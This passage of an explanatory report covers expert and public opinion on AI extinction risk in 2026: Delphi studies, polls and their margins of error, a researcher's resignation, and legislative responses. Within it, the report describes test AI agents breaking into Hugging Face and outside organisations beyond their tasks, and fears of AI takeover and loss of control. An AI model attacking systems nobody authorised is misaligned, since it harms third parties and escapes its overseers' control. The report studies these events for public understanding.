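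The survey of 111 experts also found that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The study suggests that people who want to communicate the danger should begin by explaining these concepts.

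That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, and will pick up its vocabulary. Or something else may cause both. For example, a doctoral student with friends in the AI safety community will probably absorb their terms and their fears together. A sceptic could add that experts who found the idea silly had no reason to learn its jargon. To find out whether knowledge increases concern, researchers would have to give the arguments to randomly chosen experts and compare their views with those of experts who hadn't read them.

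### A panel and a quick poll

More recent evidence comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks was likely to cause in the next five years. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions in place, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance, and all 24 more than 5 percent.

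These numbers are less alarming given the definition of a catastrophe, which included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe.

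If the 18 risks in the study were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts' answers don't commit them to a figure that high. But probably many of them were thinking more of expensive disasters than of mass death, or they overestimated individual risks when they considered them one at a time. The study is therefore more useful for ranking the dangers than for estimating their size, and it doesn't measure belief in extinction.

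The newest figures are the weakest evidence. They come from a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, an online publication, ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 39.2 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI and another 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further third found it somewhat plausible. But when asked about the greatest danger over the next decade, more researchers chose human misuse (37.9 percent) than any other answer, while 20.4 percent chose systems pursuing goals their designers didn't intend.

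Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers to suggest that unease about the pace of AI was no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners, since about 55 percent wanted to slow or stop development. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 45 to 65 percent, which may not be a majority. The published accounts don't give a response rate, and Cybernews ran the poll just after weeks of headlines about extinction, when worried researchers may have been especially keen to reply.

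The 55 percent is hard to compare with the 34 percent who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, because the wording and the samples were different. Opinion may well have moved in the meantime. No large survey of AI researchers seems to have repeated the extinction question since then.

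## July to December 2026: The extinction debate reaches the general public

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. OpenAI soon found that the intruders were probably AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that it had been testing. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, also during tests. In late August the non-profit METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined it.

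The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Until then, most of the evidence for the early steps of the loss-of-control route had come from laboratory tests, which sceptics could call artificial, whereas this attack hit a real company.

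The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case anyone needed them. They didn't mention extinction, although one signatory from OpenAI added a personal comment about a "deadly race".

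### A resignation and a reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then, for a few months, at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might "kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported more than 150 million views two days later. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it.

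Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. That week Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, and Axios reported that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if companies built one without more robust alignment.

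Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed independent evaluators working inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these.

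Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment risks, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for law, because governments could have used the extra time to write some of the rules he was now asking for.

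### Why this warning spread

Warnings about extinction were already familiar to people who followed AI, but Forlini called Coxon's the first to have truly gone mainstream, partly because it reached her group chat of reporters who don't cover technology. A friend who writes about the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

One explanation is that people now had a concrete incident in mind. Forlini and her editor thought the Hugging Face attack had given the public an example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The attack is well documented, but its effect on public attention is harder to establish. The employees' statement came out in the month of the disclosures and had more than a thousand signatories, some far more senior than Coxon, yet by Forlini's account his post was the one that got the public's attention. Apparently, an incident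 and many worried insiders were not enough to do that. The comparison is imperfect, though, because METR's findings came out between the statement and the post, and readers in September knew more about the attack.

Another explanation is that insiders were speaking plainly. The July signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone. Hinton had been nearly as blunt when he left Google in 2023, so such bluntness from someone who had resigned was not new. Hubinger's reply was more unusual because he agreed with Coxon while still working for the company Coxon had criticized. In an opinion article, *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa wrote that this agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one alarmed researcher. Axios wrote that it made the warning "vastly more explosive". Comparing how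 fast the post was spreading before and after Hubinger replied could provide a rough test of this, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. Some admirers thought he was persuasive because he had given up his shares, which was only partly right because he did not own any yet. He still made a real sacrifice, since he would have owned some after two more months.

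He also kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, a professor asked why he didn't give them up. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." A few days later, after much ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported, although he didn't say which ones. The shares could still be a reason for the post's success, since people in September may have been impressed by a sacrifice that was smaller than they thought.

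The last common explanation is that Americans were already angry about AI. Axios noted that they had been souring on it over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction. Polls can confirm this earlier anger, which probably helps explain why people were willing to believe the worst of AI companies. But it can't explain why the alarm spread in the second week of September rather than in June.

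Coxon also gave interviews on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Publicity of this kind is partly luck. Most plausibly, the July attack and existing anger had made people receptive, and Hubinger's reply turned a resignation into an argument about whether a leading company had any plan at all. This is a judgement about a single event, though, and a different post might have set off the same panic a month later.

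### No evidence of wrongdoing

Several journalists complained that Coxon had made a grave accusation without supporting it. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or an example of executives ignoring a warning sign, and pointed out that Coxon proposed no legislation. The technology writer Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, because he had revealed nothing secret about either company.

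They were right about the post. But much of what Coxon objected to was already public. The companies had said they were trying to automate AI research, and their employees had signed a statement about the danger, so he didn't need leaked emails to call the plan reckless. The next day, Hubinger also gave some support to his claim about what people inside the companies believed. His claim that both companies were behaving irresponsibly needed more evidence than he gave.

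Forlini herself saw some value in the vagueness, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they didn't first have to prove misconduct.

In November, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had let them review internal data and interview staff, and they attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward by five months partly because of this finding. METR's estimate supports what Coxon said about speed, but it does not show that anyone had been negligent.

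### Fear as advertising

A second group of critics questioned the timing, because Anthropic was weeks away from its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public). Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's reply for either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". The logic of fear marketing is that a product powerful enough to end the world may also be powerful enough to make investors rich. Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt".

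The history counts against the simplest version of this theory. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given alarming estimates before the offering, and the basic argument is older than any of the companies. Telling customers that the company had no plan for controlling its future product would also be an odd way to advertise. Coxon had no Anthropic shares, although his OpenAI shares gave him a reason to want AI companies to do well.

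The offering went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. The Business Times pointed out that investors can buy the shares whatever they think of the warnings. If the fears are overblown, they may get rich, and if the fears are justified, they will have worse problems than losing their money. The sale therefore doesn't show whether the warnings helped or hurt the business, or whether they were sincere.

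A decision that could set a company back would be better evidence. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could matter. The delay is still short, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says Amodei published his essay in the evening.

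### What an AI researcher can know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more fundamental objection in 2024. They argued that researchers' percentages for the risk of human extinction from AI are personal guesses, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike partly from the physics of orbits. For extinction from AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the likelihood, even for researchers who work at AI companies.

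This is a strong objection to Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, but not to his other claim. As head of alignment research at Anthropic, he is well placed to know whether the company has a plan for controlling a superintelligence. His admission would be worrying even without a number, at least to anyone who thinks such a system is possible. Uncertainty also doesn't make a risk small, since someone who can't calculate the probability has no better grounds for writing 0.001 percent than 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against drastic measures, such as a permanent ban, and weakest against measures such as incident reporting, which would be useful across a wide range of probabilities.

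Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raised a related complaint. He favours AI regulation and builds software for simulating institutions. He began with a standard formula from the study of disasters:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure here is every human life, but he found people vague about the other two terms. In one popular scenario, an AI agent designs a virus that kills everyone. The hazard is then the virus, and biologists are the ones to judge whether such a virus is possible. If it is, people might eventually make it without AI. So anyone who takes the scenario seriously ought to treat public health, and legal liability for the creators of dangerous viruses, as at least as urgent as AI.

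Benthall is right about public health, and biologists do have a large part in the argument about engineered pathogens. But a delay helps more than he allows, because vaccines and monitoring may improve in the meantime. A virus is also a greater threat if a hundred thousand people can build it with an AI assistant than if only a hundred experts can.

Loss of control is harder to fit into Benthall's formula, and he thought it called for social scientists to research how societies resist domination. That morning he had heard Hinton on the BBC recommending that anyone who wanted to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". As Benthall suggests, that comparison reveals little about where humanity is vulnerable. Studying who supplies an AI system's electricity and chips, and whether people could cut off that supply, would be more useful.

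### Speeches, drafts and promises

Politicians took up the subject within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

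The UN Security Council first met on AI in 2023, but at a briefing on 23 September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies told it that their industry might endanger everyone. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked countries to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and to agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control.

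Bengio, who also spoke, rejected the companies' usual excuse. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies have made. His point is fair when applied to the industry as a whole, but it is less useful to a single company that would stop if its rivals did. Such a company needs an agreement or a law, which Bengio was asking governments to provide.

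Governments disagreed about global regulation of AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global safety standards. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global body. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and was "not going to stifle growth", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

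Also on 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies suspend advanced AI development until the department had set safety requirements. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

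Superintelligence would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons in one practical respect, because inspectors can measure enriched uranium but have no similarly clear measure of superintelligence. The bill defines it roughly as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observed that regulators would have to decide when a long run of ordinary improvements had gone too far. They might have to decide before training was complete, when nobody could yet test the system. A ban could use a cruder limit, such as the computing power used in training, but it would then catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

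Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no formal means of enforcement. Two weeks later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* describes their proposal for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks and keep a register of major incidents. Under the proposal, new models would at first have no connection to outside networks.

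The scientists based their letter on the year's break-ins, so readers could accept its argument without accepting a forecast of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. He may well be right about the causes, but poor engineering is a reason for containment standards, whatever one thinks about existential risk.

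Universities mostly provided speakers and platforms. The Wharton business school's magazine published *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* by Walther (2026), a visiting scholar at the school, and Stanford hosted Coxon. In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series named after Geoffrey Hinton, over three days. He told the audience that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. It is too early to judge whether the panic has changed academic priorities, because lectures and articles require few university resources and three months is too short to create a post or a degree course.

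### The midterms and the binding acts

Sanders had wanted candidates to talk about AI before the November elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The result combines two subjects, so it could include many people who were angry about a data centre and had never thought about extinction.

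The new majority has not agreed on how to organise its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills but can't order a company to do anything. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking an existing bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents. Her changes would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

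Amodei published his own outline for a law on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted compulsory risk assessments and testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on AI that improves itself. He suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still thought stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but "laws are better".

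On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and said he would reintroduce his bill in January. He told critics who called him alarmist that they were asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the companies, and that even if the critics turned out to be right, he would "rather be safe than sorry". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) said that his speech followed Anthropic's decision to halt development of its most advanced models. That description makes the six-week training delay sound much more drastic than it was.

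None of these American proposals had become law by then. The US government took some binding steps on related subjects that autumn, including the screening policy for synthetic DNA and a Commerce Department rule of 16 November, which addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. In October the administration also lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing, which restored some outside scrutiny but did not require any company to accept it. The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

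After the election, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump also remains in office and can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

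## What polls show about public attitudes

In late September 2026, 73 percent of American adults told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In July, when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than one in 200 mentioned technology of any kind. The September panic came between the two polls, but it can't explain much of the gap, because majorities already took the danger seriously in polls from 2023 and 2025. As in the surveys of AI researchers, much of the gap arises because more people will agree that something worries them than will name it unprompted.

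### Five ways of asking

In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants tighter regulation, and 70 percent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. A student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and only about 40 percent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. One small survey at one university is weak evidence that students are more sceptical than other people.

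Later pollsters wrote their own questions. In October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First, polling for POLITICO a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, asked how large the risk was, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned respondents were. In October ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos listed extinction among the possible results of AI's growth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

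| Pollster | Fieldwork | Sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| POLITICO/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
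| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | How high the risk of human extinction from AI's growth is | 33% high risk |

Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, and might tell Public First that the risk is moderate. But they would have to tell YouGov that extinction is unlikely, and they probably wouldn't tell Ipsos that the risk is high. The same belief would count towards the majority in two of the last four polls.

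This explains the order of most of the results, but 53 percent calling extinction likely is hard to reconcile with 33 percent calling it a high risk a year later. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely should also think the risk is high. People may have used the second scale differently because they were also rating hacking and job losses, which seem much more likely. Many probably chose a point on the scale that felt about right, without a probability in mind.

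The share of people giving the stronger answers varies less between polls. In the Quinnipiac poll 38 percent were very concerned, in the POLITICO poll 37 percent called the risk significant or almost certain, and in the ABC poll 33 percent called it high. These figures suggest that a little over a third of Americans were seriously worried by the autumn of 2026, and perhaps another third would agree with a milder statement of concern. The close match may be partly luck, since the three polls asked different questions.

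### Why 1,202 people give a margin of 3.5 points

A poll's margin of error shows how far its result might be from the truth because of chance in choosing whom to interview. For a simple random sample, in which everyone is equally likely to be chosen, the usual formula for a sample the size of Quinnipiac's gives:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,202) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The two 0.5s represent an even split in opinion, which gives the widest margin. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough that about 95 in 100 samples would fall within it of the true figure. Yet Quinnipiac reported a margin of 3.5 points, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

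The difference almost certainly comes from weighting. Some people are harder to reach than others, so pollsters count the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose people under 40 are 40 percent of the population but only 200 of a poll's 1,000 interviews. Each of them then has to count as two people, and each of the 800 older people as three-quarters of a person. The age balance is now right, but the result depends heavily on 200 interviews, so it will vary more from one sample to the next. A standard approximation gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise:

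1,000² ÷ (200 × 2² + 800 × 0.75²) = 800

The margin therefore rises from 3.1 points to 3.5. By the same reasoning, Quinnipiac's 1,202 interviews were about as informative as 780 from a simple random sample.

Gallup (2026) says its margins of error include the effect of weighting, and it reports a margin of 4 points for a sample of 1,200. Other pollsters apparently leave this effect out. Public First, for example, reports a margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people, which matches the formula for a simple random sample, so the true margin is probably wider.

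A margin of error of a few points can't explain the 40-point gap between Quinnipiac's result and ABC's. The margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the effects of a badly worded question or of worried people being more willing to take part.

### Who has become more worried

Changes in opinion are best measured by repeating the same question. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September 53 percent said more harm, little changed from March. SmarterArticles claims that the warnings of September 2026 "did move the numbers", citing the POLITICO result of 63 percent, after 53 percent in the Yahoo poll a year earlier. Those two figures can't show a rise because they came from different pollsters asking different questions.

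YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the most useful data over time on extinction itself. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives fell from 45 to 44 percent. If YouGov interviewed about 300 liberals each time, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points, so the 19-point rise is very probably real. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be chance.

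Party politics is the obvious explanation, since President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but nobody seems to have tested it. It also explains only half of the pattern. Conservatives' concern stayed the same, but it should have fallen if they were simply following Trump.

Other polls find a smaller gap between the parties. In the POLITICO poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the difference was in the next category down, where 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters called the risk significant.

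Opinion on the speed of AI development may be dividing faster along party lines. In a Fox News poll in January 2026, 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the use of AI was moving too quickly, a gap of 10 points. In the three polls from September and October that Hendrix breaks down by party, the gap was between 22 and 27 points. The questions differed, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. But if the issue becomes one party's cause, it is likely to meet more resistance in Congress, where nearly every AI bill needs votes from both parties.

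### Pauses and safety standards

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and few want it to stop for good. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The highest and lowest figures came from polls taken only about a week apart:

| | Stop | Slow down | Keep the current pace | Go faster |
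|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 12% | 43% | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 30% | 47% | 14% | 5% |

The wording probably explains most of this. CBS offered the options of stopping or slowing development without qualification. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options, which gives a good reason for choosing them and suggests that the halt will end. To someone who wants safer AI, keeping the current pace then sounds like skipping the safety evaluation. Public First instead offered the view that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks. 48 percent chose this view, while 31 percent preferred to continue for the benefits.

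The 77 percent is therefore better evidence of support for making companies prove that their systems are safe, and should not be cited as support for a permanent ban on superintelligence like the one Bernie Sanders proposed. When Quinnipiac asked directly about safety requirements, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent disagreed. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

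Support this broad is unusual in American politics. It is also easy to express, because the question includes only one drawback, slower development, and omits others such as higher prices or losing customers to a foreign company. Support would probably fall if opponents campaigned against a particular bill.

### Hacking, jobs and misuse come first

Even people thinking about the dangers of AI tend to put extinction low on the list. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction came last, at 33 percent. Respondents were rating how large each risk is, so their answers don't show which danger they most want the government to prevent. Someone could sensibly think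 that hacking is far more probable but that extinction matters more.

People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry about misuse. AI researchers also tend to rank misuse first in surveys. This ranking shouldn't count as doubt about extinction, because someone who chose misuse may be imagining a terrorist killing everyone with an engineered pathogen.

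Job loss is the more familiar fear, although people seem to worry more about other people's jobs than their own. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of workers thought technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Far more, 65 percent, saw a high risk to jobs in general.

In the spring of 2026, Chapman University asked Americans how frightened they were of each item on a long list, as it does in its regular survey. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. No fear about AI had made the top ten before, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

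### What people mention without a list

Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Between January and July 2026, the category "Advancement of computers/technology" reached 1 percent once, in April, and was below half a percent in the other six months. In July, fewer than about six people out of 1,200 gave an answer in that category, while 28 percent named the government or poor leadership and 12 percent named immigration.

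AI had low salience in the spring it ranked third among the fears on Chapman's list, since almost nobody mentioned it to Gallup unprompted. Gallup's result covers all technology, so the share thinking of extinction must have been even smaller. The July interviews finished on the 19th, well before the September panic, so these figures can't show whether the panic made AI come to mind more readily.

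SmarterArticles makes a similar point with weaker evidence. It treats AI's absence from the 16 domestic worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey as a sign that Americans don't volunteer it, but respondents were answering from a fixed list and couldn't choose AI because it wasn't included.

By the autumn, AI had become a moderate priority for voters. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35 percent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war in Iran. These five figures add up to 337 percent, so respondents named more than three issues on average and could include AI without leaving out another issue.

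Gallup's pre-election poll of 1,057 registered voters used a stricter test, whether an issue was "extremely important". The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, as Saad reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Half of voters rated the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care. The issue closest to AI was data centre construction, at 30 percent. Climate change ranked last of the eleven issues at 29 percent, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* (2026).

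These figures are lower than the NBC exit poll's, but that poll combined AI with data centres, and voters differ from adults in general. In the ABC poll, 72 percent opposed building a data centre in their own community. None of these polls shows how many people considered extinction when they voted.

Politicians had not expected AI to matter much to voters. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, while 6 percent chose AI or data centres. Advisers who shared this view had little reason to raise the risk of extinction with their senators, even if many voters said they were concerned about it.

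### An evening at Harvard

If people rank extinction risk low because they have never heard a proper case for it, hearing one should change their answers. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions from the audience.

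People filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room.

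The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. That sounds like a big jump, but most people didn't move at all. Twenty-nine of the 89 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 stayed put. Using the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The effect was largest among newcomers:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
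|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, so that group's downward movement is too small to interpret. People also described their earlier familiarity only after the talk, and those impressed by it might have felt that they had known very little.

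The study's main limit is that the audience chose to come. People who attend a talk with that title are probably already curious about the danger, and the average attendee's starting figure was about three times the average for AI researchers in 2023. The study is fair evidence that interested newcomers can become more worried in an hour, but it doesn't show how people who think the subject is silly would respond. There was also no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, and he is also one of the study's two authors.

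Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the matched audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, so few people were left to persuade on that question. The survey didn't ask whether people would do anything about the risk.

### Outside the United States

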